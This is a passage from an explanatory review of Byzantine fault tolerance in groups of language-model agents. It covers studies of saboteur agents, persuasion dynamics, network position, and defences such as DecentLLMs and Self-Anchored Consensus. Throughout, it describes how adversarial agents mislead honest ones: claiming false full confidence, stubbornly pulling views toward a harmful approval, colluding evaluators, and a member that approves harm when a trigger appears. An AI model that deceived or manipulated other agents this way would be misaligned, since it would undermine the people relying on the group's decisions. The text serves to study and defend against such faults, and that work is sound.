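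The saving depends on the strong assumption that a deceitful member will not also fall silent or misbehave in some third way, and few companies could promise that about a language model that has already lied. The classes also cover only threats to agreement. A misaligned member that votes for every harmful change and reports the same vote to every other member is neither deceitful nor an obstacle to a decision, so this threat model has no class for the harm it does.

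### Language-model agents that are honest and Byzantine at once

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) divides agents that answer questions together into reliable, faulty and adversarial ones. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers, whether from limited ability or by chance. Adversarial agents act arbitrarily and may tell different neighbours different things. The paper calls both faulty and adversarial agents Byzantine, because a reliable agent can't tell a mistaken message from a malicious one. It also calls both reliable and faulty agents honest, so a faulty agent is both honest and Byzantine, which the classical usage rules out.

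A group needs to protect its reliable agents from a faulty agent's wrong answers, but ideally it also helps the faulty agent correct them. Lee and colleagues therefore describe faulty agents as temporarily Byzantine. In their method, each agent grades its neighbours' answers for itself, discards some of the worst and revises its own answer. They tested it on groups of four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. On mathematics problems, the weak models' accuracy rose from 42–44% to 55–60% over six rounds, depending on which agents could communicate. On five sets of commonsense questions, it stayed at about 50%. Exchanging answers with stronger models can therefore correct some of a weak model's errors, but not reliably.

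The experiments are less informative about adversaries. The adversarial agent returned answers from a weak model and claimed full confidence in them. Because the method ignores claimed confidence, this adversary resembled a weak agent that never improves. When Lee and colleagues replaced both weak agents with additional adversaries, most of the honest agents still solved between 83% and 93% of 30 problems, compared with 87% to 97% before. An agent that chose its lies to suit its audience might do far more damage, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one type of attack is a limitation of their study.

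### Systematic and scattered error

Suppose one member always overlooks keys that other systems need only once a quarter, and another misreads one request in five at random. Asking again will usually get the right answer from the second member, but the first will repeat its mistake.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

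error = bias² + variance.

On a multiple-choice question, a model's bias is its tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and its variance is its tendency to give different answers on different runs. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. In science questions, programming tasks and questionnaires about safety, errors were more scattered when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were more scattered in the longer attempts, although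 accuracy was about the same. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made less scattered errors on easy questions and more scattered errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

Voting reduces only errors that vary between voters. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 o4-mini answers per science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Suppose each of the committee's seven members has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful change, independently of the others. The chance that at least five approve it is about 0.5%. If all seven share a blind spot that affects 20% of harmful changes, the chance is 20%, and adding members with the same blind spot doesn't reduce it.

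Hägele and colleagues go further and suggest that advanced AI will tend to fail through something like industrial accidents more often than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics dispute this conclusion. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper blurs its technical definition of incoherence with the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's single measure of incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

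The measurements are better supported than the forecast. Bias doesn't show that a model has a goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may not know the right one. An average over ordinary questions would also be of little use for detecting the agent that waits for a contractor's name. That agent would add almost nothing to the total error until the name appeared, and then it might make the same choice on every run.

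### Should every fault count as Byzantine?

If the company puts every misbehaving member in a single worst-case class, it does not have to guess at their motives. Aiyer and colleagues add that testing a protocol against a list of known attacks is not enough, because members may devise tactics that the designer did not imagine. Treating a member as less dangerous than it is also carries more risk than the opposite mistake. If the company treats a clumsy member as Byzantine, it runs more members than it needs. If it treats a liar as a member that can only crash, it might run a committee of five that decides by three votes, which is enough to tolerate two crashes. One liar that votes both ways could then produce two opposite decisions.

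Treating every faulty participant as Byzantine requires a larger group and discards information. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) discusses epistemic faults, in which members follow every rule but judge wrongly. The paper accepts that treating such members as Byzantine may be a sound precaution. But doing so hides the difference between errors that support the same bad decision, which threaten safety, and errors spread across different decisions, which mostly prevent the group from deciding.

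The lost information matters most when the company has to choose a remedy.

| What the member does | Kind of participant | What colleagues see | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads requests at random | Incompetent | A wrong report, the same to everyone | Ask it several times, or retrain it |
| Always overlooks the same dependency | Incompetent | A wrong report, the same to everyone | Retrain it, or replace it with a different model |
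| Skips checks to save effort | Misaligned | A plausible report | Demand proof of each check, then retrain or replace it |
| Approves harm when a trigger appears | Misaligned | Good conduct until the trigger | Contain it by removing its access, then replace it |
| Believes a forged log | Benign | A wrong report, the same to everyone | Secure the log |
| Loses its connection | Benign | Silence | Wait, or restart it |

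The wrong remedy can leave a fault in place. Restarting a member at regular intervals, as Castro and Liskov do with their replicas, clears a corrupted memory but reloads the same misaligned model. Retraining on the same objective can also fail, because it addresses a model's departure from that objective but not the objective's departure from what its designers intended. Hägele and colleagues count both as bias. Since diagnosis takes time and several of these members send identical messages, the company may have to contain a suspect member before it knows which kind it is.

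The worst-case class is therefore safer for counting votes, while the distinction between misaligned, incompetent and benign participants is more useful for repairs. A company can justify a smaller committee only if something prevents the worse behaviour, such as signatures that expose a double vote. Trusting members' motives is not enough, since even a loyal member may vote both ways by mistake.

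## What do a few Byzantine members do to a group of language-model agents?

The classical bounds describe members that run a fixed program, but a language-model agent reads what other members write and decides each time how to respond. A saboteur can therefore do damage without breaking the protocol, by persuading or confusing the honest members. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage a few saboteurs do, and in the simplest ones the agents only have to agree on a number.

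### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) has groups of agents play a game in which each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. The group has to settle on one of these numbers, and no agent has a reason to prefer one over another. In every round, each agent announces a number with a short justification, reads all the other announcements, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

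Berdoz and colleagues first ran the game 600 times without saboteurs, and only 41.6% of the runs succeeded. Each group ran on one of two small Qwen3 models. Groups using the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups using the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. A very short program would have succeeded every time by having every agent adopt the lowest number announced in the first round and then vote to stop.

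Mentioning in the instructions that saboteurs might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even when there were none. The agents also took about twice as long to agree.

The researchers then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents running the larger model, with 25 runs for each number of saboteurs. A saboteur could announce any number and give false reasons for it, but it had to send everyone the same message, so it could not equivocate. Even one saboteur made agreement much rarer (the paper plots these results without stating percentages). The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong value, so the saboteurs damaged liveness far more than safety.

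The experiment's design partly explains that pattern. Berdoz and colleagues told the saboteurs to prevent agreement and advised them that voting to continue was usually best, so the experiment provides little evidence about a saboteur that wants one particular number. The stopping rule also meant that if three or four saboteurs voted to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. Finally, one line of the honest agents' instructions required all agents to propose the same value, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter line would have waited for the saboteurs to propose the same value, which they were never going to do.

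The bound N > 3f doesn't explain these failures. Groups with one, two or three saboteurs satisfy it, and only the group with four does not. Since everyone receives the same messages in this game, the lowest-number rule would bring the honest agents to agreement even with four saboteurs, though perhaps on a number that a saboteur chose. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that prompted agents can fail to agree well inside the range where classical algorithms are certain to converge. Fully connected groups reached agreement again once ordinary code filtered the values each agent received, discarding the most extreme ones as classical algorithms do. Agents that have only been asked to cooperate may fall far short of what a correct algorithm can achieve within the bound.

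### Noticing a betrayal and failing to respond

A group may do badly even when its honest members identify the saboteur immediately. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied this with a Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Each of four players hunts either stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10 points. A player that hunts hare earns 3 whatever the others do, and a player that hunts stag earns nothing if anyone hunts hare. Before choosing, every player broadcasts a single non-binding word.

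The study had 720 trials of five rounds each, with 20 per condition. The main group had one agent from each of the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and later groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Byzantine player was a fixed script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare.

Without a saboteur, all four players in the main group hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With one saboteur, this never happened, but that result follows from the rules, because one player hunting hare spoils the hunt. One member could likewise block a committee of seven that required seven approvals.

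The other three players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Their written reasoning shows they had noticed the betrayal by then, yet they still hunted stag 38% of the time in the fifth round. Their average earnings fell from 8.0 points per round to 1.5, half of what they would have earned by all switching to hare.

Models responded differently to betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, and players that did so earned 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and earned 0.45. After four betrayals in a row, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated friendly words might be a sign of growing trust. El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative could make them easy to exploit, but say they can't separate the effect of training from that of model size or design. The split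 between models is also not entirely stable, since GPT-4o switched permanently in every four-player trial in which it was not the saboteur, but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players.

When the saboteur betrayed the group only half the time, more of the other agents kept cooperating, and 48% of them still hunted stag in the last round. The saboteur averaged 2.64 points per round and the others 2.37, both less than a player earns by always hunting hare.

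El Mir and colleagues also ran the game without the saboteur and restricted whose words each agent could see. When they told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' words, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same words without telling the agents, all four hunted stag in 100% of rounds. They conclude that agents stop cooperating because they worry about what they can't see, not because they lack information.

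The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The open version asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, while the silent version left out the number of players. Even when every agent could see every word, cooperation was 70% with the open version and 100% with the silent one, so at least part of the effect comes from the wording. As with the warning about saboteurs in the number game, a prompt that invites suspicion can harm a group with no saboteur.

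### How one stubborn member moves the rest

The saboteurs in these two games set out to block or exploit the group. A saboteur that wants a particular decision has to change the honest members' minds, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe how it can do so with a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed for human groups in 1990. Each member holds a view, here a number between 0 (certain that the change is harmful) and 1 (certain that it is safe). In every round it mixes its own first view with what the group now thinks. In the simplest version,

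new view = g × own first view + (1 − g) × average of all current views,

where g, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the member holds on to its first view. The full model also lets members give extra weight to their own latest view and listen to some colleagues more than others.

Suppose three honest agents start at 0 and one Byzantine agent stays at 1 throughout. Each honest agent puts weight 0.2 on its own first view and 0.8 on the average of all four. After one round the average is 0.25, so the honest agents move to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. After two rounds they are at 0.32, and after three at about 0.39. They stop moving at the value x that the formula leaves unchanged:

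x = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (3x + 1)/4,

which gives x = 0.5. The Byzantine agent is one member of four and has pulled the other three halfway to its position.

If the honest agents instead put weight 0.5 on their first views, the same calculation gives x = 0.2. If they put no weight on their first views, x = 1, meaning they end up fully adopting the Byzantine agent's position. The Byzantine agent needs no special credibility for this, only enough rounds, and after ten rounds the honest agents are already at about 0.94.

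Most of this effect builds up after the first round. With g = 0.2, the Byzantine agent's message moves the honest agents by 0.2 in the first round, and the remaining 0.3 builds up because each honest agent then hears from two others that have also shifted. Their agreement looks like independent support, although all of it comes from the same source. An honest agent's initial view helps it resist this drift because that view is used again in every round's calculation.

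The committee of seven is exposed in the same way. If two Byzantine members stay at 1 and five honest members start at 0 with g = 0.2, the honest members settle at 0.53. If each approves any change it considers more likely safe than not, all five approve, and the harmful change passes unanimously. This happens even though the committee has only two Byzantine members, neither equivocates, and the software counts every vote correctly. The quorum argument does not account for the discussion before the vote, which changed how the honest members voted.

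Making members more stubborn would reduce the danger, but they would also ignore an honest member who has found the payroll key. Adding members also helps, because one Byzantine member among seven would bring the other six only to 0.36.

Language-model agents do not calculate their views with this formula, so Abedini and colleagues tested how closely it describes their discussions. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, on 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a task. In each of ten rounds, every agent stated how likely it considered each possible answer. The attacker was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut everyone else. With the weights that best fit the recorded views, the formula accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation in those views, depending on the model and task.

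Abedini and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict new data, which is harder than fitting data after the fact. When they fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. However, views usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last rounds the easiest to predict. The fit was weakest for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, whose views changed more erratically. The results suggest that the formula is a good summary of how these agents influence one another on multiple-choice questions, but they don't show whether it also describes a long argument over technical evidence.

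### Where the faulty member sits

A member's influence also depends on which members receive its messages. In a star network, the other members exchange messages only with a central member, the hub. Many multi-agent systems have this form, with a coordinator that hands out tasks and collects results. Abedini and colleagues compared an attacker at the hub of a star, one at its edge, and one in a group where everyone talks to everyone. They measured how many initially correct answers the attacker turned into wrong ones, using only questions that all honest agents ended up answering correctly without an attacker.

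The middle column below shows the formula's results for four members, one of them stubborn, with g = 0.2 as before. The right-hand column shows the measured results for groups of six, averaged over models, tasks and instructions.

| Position of the stubborn member | Where honest members settle in the formula | Correct answers turned wrong in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 65% |
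| Fully connected group | 0.50 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.47 (hub), 0.37 (other members) | 24% |

Members at the edge have nothing to compare the hub's message with, so only their own initial views limit its influence on them. According to the formula, one attacker's influence shrinks toward zero as a fully connected group grows, provided that everyone gets equal attention, but an attacker at the hub keeps its influence over each member however many there are. In the experiments, growing the group from four to eight agents generally lowered the attacker's success, and it helped least when the attacker was at the hub.

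The model mattered about as much as the position. In one comparison, a stubborn and persuasive attacker's average success rate across the three positions ranged from 9% against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 49% against Ministral-3-14B.

An early and much-cited result on how to structure groups of agents seems to favour central control. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted six existing systems of two to five agents into three types. In a linear system, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat one, the agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchical one, a higher-level agent, such as the judge of a debate, oversees others that also talk among themselves. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged the quality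 of texts.

The researchers made one agent faulty at a time. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made errors the other agents would struggle to notice, or altered its messages directly, by default changing a fifth of the lines in each. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several attempts at the same task and can notice when one is wrong.

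The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault, but the sizes of their losses are less certain. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchy's losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, which cannot average to 5.5%. The comparison may also be uneven, because both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones only wrote code, the task where a faulty agent did the most damage (22.6%, against 4.7% in translation).

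The faulty agent in the main experiments was always a worker. Huang and colleagues also tried putting a faulty agent in charge in two systems, which they class as linear and flat. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the coding score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, where one agent instructs another, the score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty instructor.

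Later studies confirm that a fault near the centre is worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted errors in star-shaped systems and found that they spread more widely from the hub than from the edge. In a system built with the LangGraph framework, an error at the hub reached every agent. In the Stag Hunt, honest players in a star hunted stag 28% of the time with the saboteur at the edge and 13% with the saboteur at the hub. The rate in a star was only 24% with no saboteur, so the edge saboteur did no visible harm beyond that of the star and its suspicious wording.

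Hierarchy's advantage over flat structures has held up less well. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared the three structures when the fault lies in a message between agents. Linear and hierarchical systems lost 96.5% to 97.2% of the success they had without faults, while flat systems lost 36.8% to 61.6%. In this study, the flat system had a second direct path for the evidence that later agents needed, while the hierarchy had only one. The flat system's advantage shrank when the fault occurred before the evidence reached that second path.

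The two results are compatible because the better structure in each study let someone see more than one account of the same thing. Huang's hierarchies did this by having several workers on one task, and the flat system did it by giving the evidence a second route. A company can learn more from the number of separate routes by which a fact can reach the deciding agent than from what the designer calls the structure.

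A second route mostly removed failures that gave some sign of trouble, and silent failures remained about as common. *When Messages Go Wrong* recorded whether failures were silent in a subset of its runs. In that subset, flat systems failed 32.1% of the time and linear ones 94.6%. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the flat systems' failures and 18.6% of the linear ones', or about 17% of all runs in both cases.

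*ResMAS* (2026) found that a hierarchical layout withstood errors better than a centralised one with the same prompts, and that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and of links between them. Larger groups agreed less often in the number game, but that game requires every honest agent to end up with the same value, whereas *ResMAS* measures whether the group copes with errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) derives formulas in which the spread of an error depends on who talks to whom, and also on where the error enters and which agent's output counts as the group's answer.

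If a coordinator summarised all seven findings for the committee, the members would send many fewer messages, but the fully connected group would become a star network. If the coordinator were Byzantine, the other members would have no second account of the findings to check its summary against.

### Can one honest member hold out against six?

One study appears to contradict much of this. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that groups of seven language-model agents keep working with six malicious members, although the bound N > 3f allows only two. When these groups were fully connected, their joint answer was right for nine of ten mathematics problems and eight of ten questions about safety.

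The six malicious agents in these tests were error-prone rather than hostile. They were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. They received the same instruction to be a helpful assistant as the honest agent, and none was told to lie, collude or equivocate. Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions per task on which the stronger model does well and the weaker one often fails.

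The supposedly malicious agents often answered the mathematics problems correctly. Before any discussion in the fully connected group, 63% of all answers were correct, or 4.4 out of seven on average. Even if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the other agents must have been right more than half the time. A simple majority vote could therefore have solved many of these problems without any resistance to saboteurs.

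Discussion had a larger effect on the safety questions, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, and that the agents should answer. The share of correct responses rose from 27% before discussion to 74% after it. One better-informed agent can evidently persuade several weaker ones, at least when they are open to changing their answers. Its position mattered a great deal. In a star network, the group got nine of ten questions right with the honest agent at the hub and one with it at the edge.

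The Friedkin–Johnsen formula would predict this if the honest agent is firm and its colleagues are easily swayed. The formula does not account for who is right, so the same readiness to listen that let GPT-4o-mini correct its colleagues would let a persistent liar mislead them.

The one-third bound would stand even if the six agents had been hostile. It means that every protocol with too few honest members fails under some behaviour of the faulty ones, so a group that survives one particular behaviour does not disprove the bound.

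The bound also concerns agreement among honest members, and a single honest member has no one to disagree with. Lamport and colleagues noted that their problem is vacuous when there are f traitors and fewer than f + 2 generals. A group of seven agents with six traitors falls into this category, since it would need at least eight members.

Zheng and colleagues instead measured accuracy on questions that each agent can work out alone. An honest agent that ignored the other six would still have been as accurate as GPT-4o-mini is by itself. Their baseline shows how far this test is from Byzantine agreement. In it, a fully connected group of seven "traditional agents" that simply hold fixed answers tolerates three wrong members. That is also more than the bound permits, and it requires only a majority of correct answers.

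Zheng and colleagues then built a protocol that gives more weight to confident answers, but they tested it against similarly mild opponents. Lee and colleagues object that such methods assume Byzantine agents report their confidence honestly. In their own tests, where the adversary misreported its confidence, earlier approaches collapsed.

Much of the committee's work depends on facts that, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, can't be found by reasoning alone. For example, a member that can't inspect the company's storage can't work out whether the database server has a complete backup. A real test of the six-of-seven claim would need six agents that work together to deceive the seventh about something it can't check.

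## Which defences have been built, and what does each assume?

The simplest defence is the redundancy that deVadoss and Artzt propose, in which 3f + 1 diverse AI modules act only when a quorum agrees. The classical theorems cover only the agreement. To argue that redundancy makes AI systems safer, deVadoss and Artzt rely on analogy and on imagined uses in cars, chat assistants and drone swarms.

The main precedent for these defences is the Space Shuttle, which had four flight computers that ran in step and voted out any that disagreed. All four ran the same software to stay exactly in step, so one design error could affect all of them. A fifth computer carried independently written software as a backup. The Shuttle therefore got exact comparison from the first four computers and diversity from the fifth, whereas a group of diverse language models needs both from the same members.

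One of the imagined uses also shows how a majority vote can go wrong. Five modules in a self-driving car assess an object on the road. Four identify it as a plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt assume the object is a bag, in which case the vote is right, but elsewhere they concede that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. If the car instead stopped whenever any one module raised an alarm, a single faulty module could stop it at any time.

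For five modules, one of them faulty, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting once three or four have approved, but three is too few. Two groups of three drawn from five may share only one member, and if that member is faulty, it can vote for both "brake" and "continue", giving each three votes. The overlap condition is 2q − N > f, where q is the quorum size, N the number of modules and f the number that are faulty, so the quorum must be at least four.

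### Votes that never match exactly

Before a group can count votes, it must determine which ones match. A computer can compare the outputs of ordinary replicas character by character, but language models that agree completely may still word their answers differently.

deVadoss and Artzt describe a quick vote that shows the problem. Each module broadcasts a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its output. If all the hashes match, the modules are done. Otherwise they exchange full outputs, and each adopts the most common one. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so "the server is safe to switch off" and "you can safely switch off the server" would count as a disagreement. Exchanging the full texts wouldn't help, because each text would have one supporter.

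They offer two ways around this. The modules can reduce each output to a command or label from a fixed list and vote on those. Or one module can propose an output and the others can vote on whether it is acceptable.

The committee of seven already does the first when its members vote to approve or reject a change, but the reduction loses information. One member might approve switching off the database server because it found a complete backup of the customer records, and another because it believes the server holds no records. At least one of them is wrong about the server, but the tally shows only two approvals.

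Three later designs overcome the same obstacle without directly testing whether two free-text answers mean the same thing. In one, separate agents grade the answers, and the group compares the grades. In another, a short program extracts the final number or choice from each answer. In the third, each agent grades the answers it receives. Their tests all used questions with known correct answers, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions.

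### Scoring answers without a leader

In many Byzantine protocols, one member, the leader, proposes and the others vote. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) identifies two drawbacks when the members are language models. A faulty leader wastes a round, and several in a row can cause a long delay because each round needs slow model calls. A quorum may also accept a mediocre proposal from the leader when another member has a better one.

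DecentLLMs, which Jo designed with Chanik Park, has no leader. It divides the agents into workers, which answer questions, and evaluators, which grade the answers.

1. Every worker answers the question on its own and sends its answer to all the evaluators. A classical broadcast protocol prevents a worker from giving different evaluators different answers.
2. Every evaluator grades every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria. These cover contradicted facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic.
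3. The evaluators broadcast their grades by the same kind of protocol. Each then combines the grades for every answer with a formula called the geometric median, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a given set of points. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 82 and 85 out of 100, and two colluding ones score it 0. The average drops to 49, but the median is 80, which is still an honest evaluator's score.

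Once the grades are published, the models' randomness no longer matters, because every honest evaluator applies the same formula to the same grades and so chooses the same answer. Castro and Liskov dealt with differing clocks in a similar way, by having the machines agree on the inputs before calculating.

Jo and Park's paper contains no theorem, though Chu credits it with proving that groups of randomly varying agents need new verification methods, which no classical protocol supplies. The paper assumes that honest agents' answers don't fall far below what a known probability distribution would predict, and it leaves getting consistent output from such agents to future work. Its design relies on classical broadcast to reach agreement. Chu's argument that classical protocols can't verify an agent's opaque reasoning may still be right.

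Jo tested DecentLLMs on 100 multiple-choice problems from MMLU-Pro, a demanding exam benchmark. It answered 71% correctly, compared with 64% when agents accepted a leader's proposal by a two-thirds vote and 50% when they accepted it by a simple majority. For the two leader-based figures, Jo assumed that agents vote for any proposal better than their own answer and that the leader proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, so a typical leader might do better. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus however many agents were faulty, but the speed comparison also assumes the worst case for the leader-based systems, in which one faulty leader follows another.

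The defence depends on how well the evaluators grade. In one example Jo reports in detail, eight honest evaluators, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the same wrong answer anywhere from 17 to 94 out of 100. Another wrong answer ranked above two correct ones. The winning answer was correct, but Jo concludes that the grading needs to become more reliable.

Jo then added colluding evaluators, which gave full marks to a faulty worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose an honest worker's answer when there were six colluders, but chose the faulty worker's answer when there were seven. Jo treats six colluders as the limit, yet elsewhere describes an honest majority as sufficient, and eight honest evaluators out of fifteen are a majority.

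A likely reason is that the honest evaluators disagreed with one another and the colluders did not. The geometric median is the point where equal pulls toward every set of grades balance. The colluders' seven identical sets have a combined pull of seven. The eight honest sets differ across the five criteria, so their pulls partly cancel out. If their combined pull is seven or less, the median lands exactly on the colluders' grades. An honest majority therefore protects the result only if its members also give similar grades.

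The faulty workers in these tests were easy to catch, because Jo made them by inserting advertisements into answers and changing numbers at random. Jo acknowledges that disagreement among honest evaluators could do more harm if faulty answers looked better. A worker that wrote a careful argument for a wrong conclusion might get high marks even if every evaluator were honest.

### Weighting votes by confidence

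A group could avoid separate evaluators by asking each member how confident it is. deVadoss and Artzt suggest this as future work, giving the example of a car in fog that should rely more on its radar than its camera. Zheng and colleagues built such a scheme, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance).

It measures confidence in one of two ways. The simpler way is to have the agent add a number between 0 and 1 to its answer. The other uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Zheng and colleagues averaged these over the words of an answer and trained a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer was right. The best classifiers were correct on 84% to 95% of test cases, depending on the model and task.

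The voting rule has two stages. First, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Then the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

Zheng and colleagues tested the rule on the same kind of group as in their first experiments, with one stronger model and six weaker ones. With stated confidence, the results varied widely. In fully connected groups, the share of correct answers rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics problems, but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions. When a weak model was the hub of a star network, the share fell from 17% to 4%.

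With the internal readings, the share of agents answering correctly in fully connected groups rose from 14% to 100% on both tasks. The starting figure is one in seven, so only the stronger model was right at first, and the readings identified it on every question. Each task again had only ten questions, chosen to favour the stronger model.

A single Byzantine member can defeat the version with stated confidence. Suppose six committee members correctly vote to reject a change with a confidence of 0.9 each, and one Byzantine member votes to approve it with a confidence of 1.0. In the first stage, all six adopt the Byzantine member's answer. They would also lose in the second stage, because an average confidence of 1.0 beats an average of 0.9 regardless of how many members gave each answer.

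Lee and colleagues tested this attack. They put four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a group with three adversaries that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. Alone, the four solved every problem from HMMT-25, a mathematics competition. After CP-WBFT, they had the right answer to 10% of the problems. Another test used problems from the AIME 2025 competition and a fully connected group of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% to zero.

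Readings of a model's activations are harder to fake, since an agent can't change them by typing a different number. A company that runs all seven models on its own machines can take these readings itself, but one that rents models from outside providers usually can't see their activations. If members belong to other parties, the company would have to accept whatever readings those parties report. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifiers on honest mistakes and didn't test whether a model that knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one would look confident.

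### Grading what arrives

Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each agent first answers the question and grades its own answer between 0 and 1. To grade an answer, it solves the problem again and compares the results. The agents then repeat four steps for a fixed number of rounds (six in the experiments).

1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
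2. It grades every answer it receives.
3. From the answers it graded below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Here F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it expects.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their grades, then keeps or revises its own answer and grades the result.

Suppose F = 3 and a committee member has graded its own answer 0.7 and its colleagues' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Four of these grades are below 0.7. The member discards the three lowest-graded answers and reads the answers graded 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

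Self-Anchored Consensus adapts the filter that classical algorithms use when members have to agree on a number. The classical filter usually trims values at both ends, because a liar may report a value that is too high or too low. Self-Anchored Consensus trims only the answers that the receiver grades lowest. An answer graded above the receiver's own always gets through, so the filter doesn't stop a lie that the receiver finds convincing.

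Discarding messages can also split a group. Suppose no agent in either of two clusters has more than one contact in the other. With F = 1, each agent might discard that one contact, and the clusters could settle on different answers. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group.

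The condition requires the network's robustness to be at least F + 1. If every member ignores up to F neighbours, robustness falls by at most F, so it is still at least 1. In a network with robustness 1, at least one member's information can reach everyone else, directly or through others. A fully connected group of seven has robustness 4, so it meets the condition for F up to 3.

That figure doesn't contradict the bound N > 3f, which allows only two traitors among seven, because Lee and colleagues don't guarantee that honest members end up with the same answer or the right one. Besides the path for information, they guarantee that every answer a member keeps is graded at least as high as the lowest-graded answer from a reliable agent. Each member assigns its own grades, so the guarantee means little if the member misjudges a reliable agent's answer.

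Lee and colleagues state the quality guarantee for all members, but it can also fail for a weak one. Suppose such a member grades its own answer 0.1, an adversary's 0.2 and every reliable member's 0.9. The filter can discard only answers graded below the member's own, so it keeps the adversary's. The weak member can still choose a reliable one's answer when it revises, but that choice depends on its own judgement, not on the filter.

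The method kept GPT-5.6 Sol at 93% on the HMMT-25 problems against the three adversaries that had defeated CP-WBFT. On AIME 2025, strong agents started at 74% to 78% and ended at 67% to 70%. The filter therefore prevented a collapse, but the strong agents still did slightly worse than they would have alone. With seven agents, six rounds of grading and revising take 91 model calls, compared with seven when each agent answers independently.

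These tests used a crude attack in which the adversaries sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions, so any agent able to solve the problem could see that they were wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may grade correct answers low, discard them and stay wrong even when its neighbours are reliable. They tested only groups of seven and nine agents, without tools or longer conversations.

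| Defence | How the group compares answers | If a faulty member claims full confidence | If those who judge answers are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
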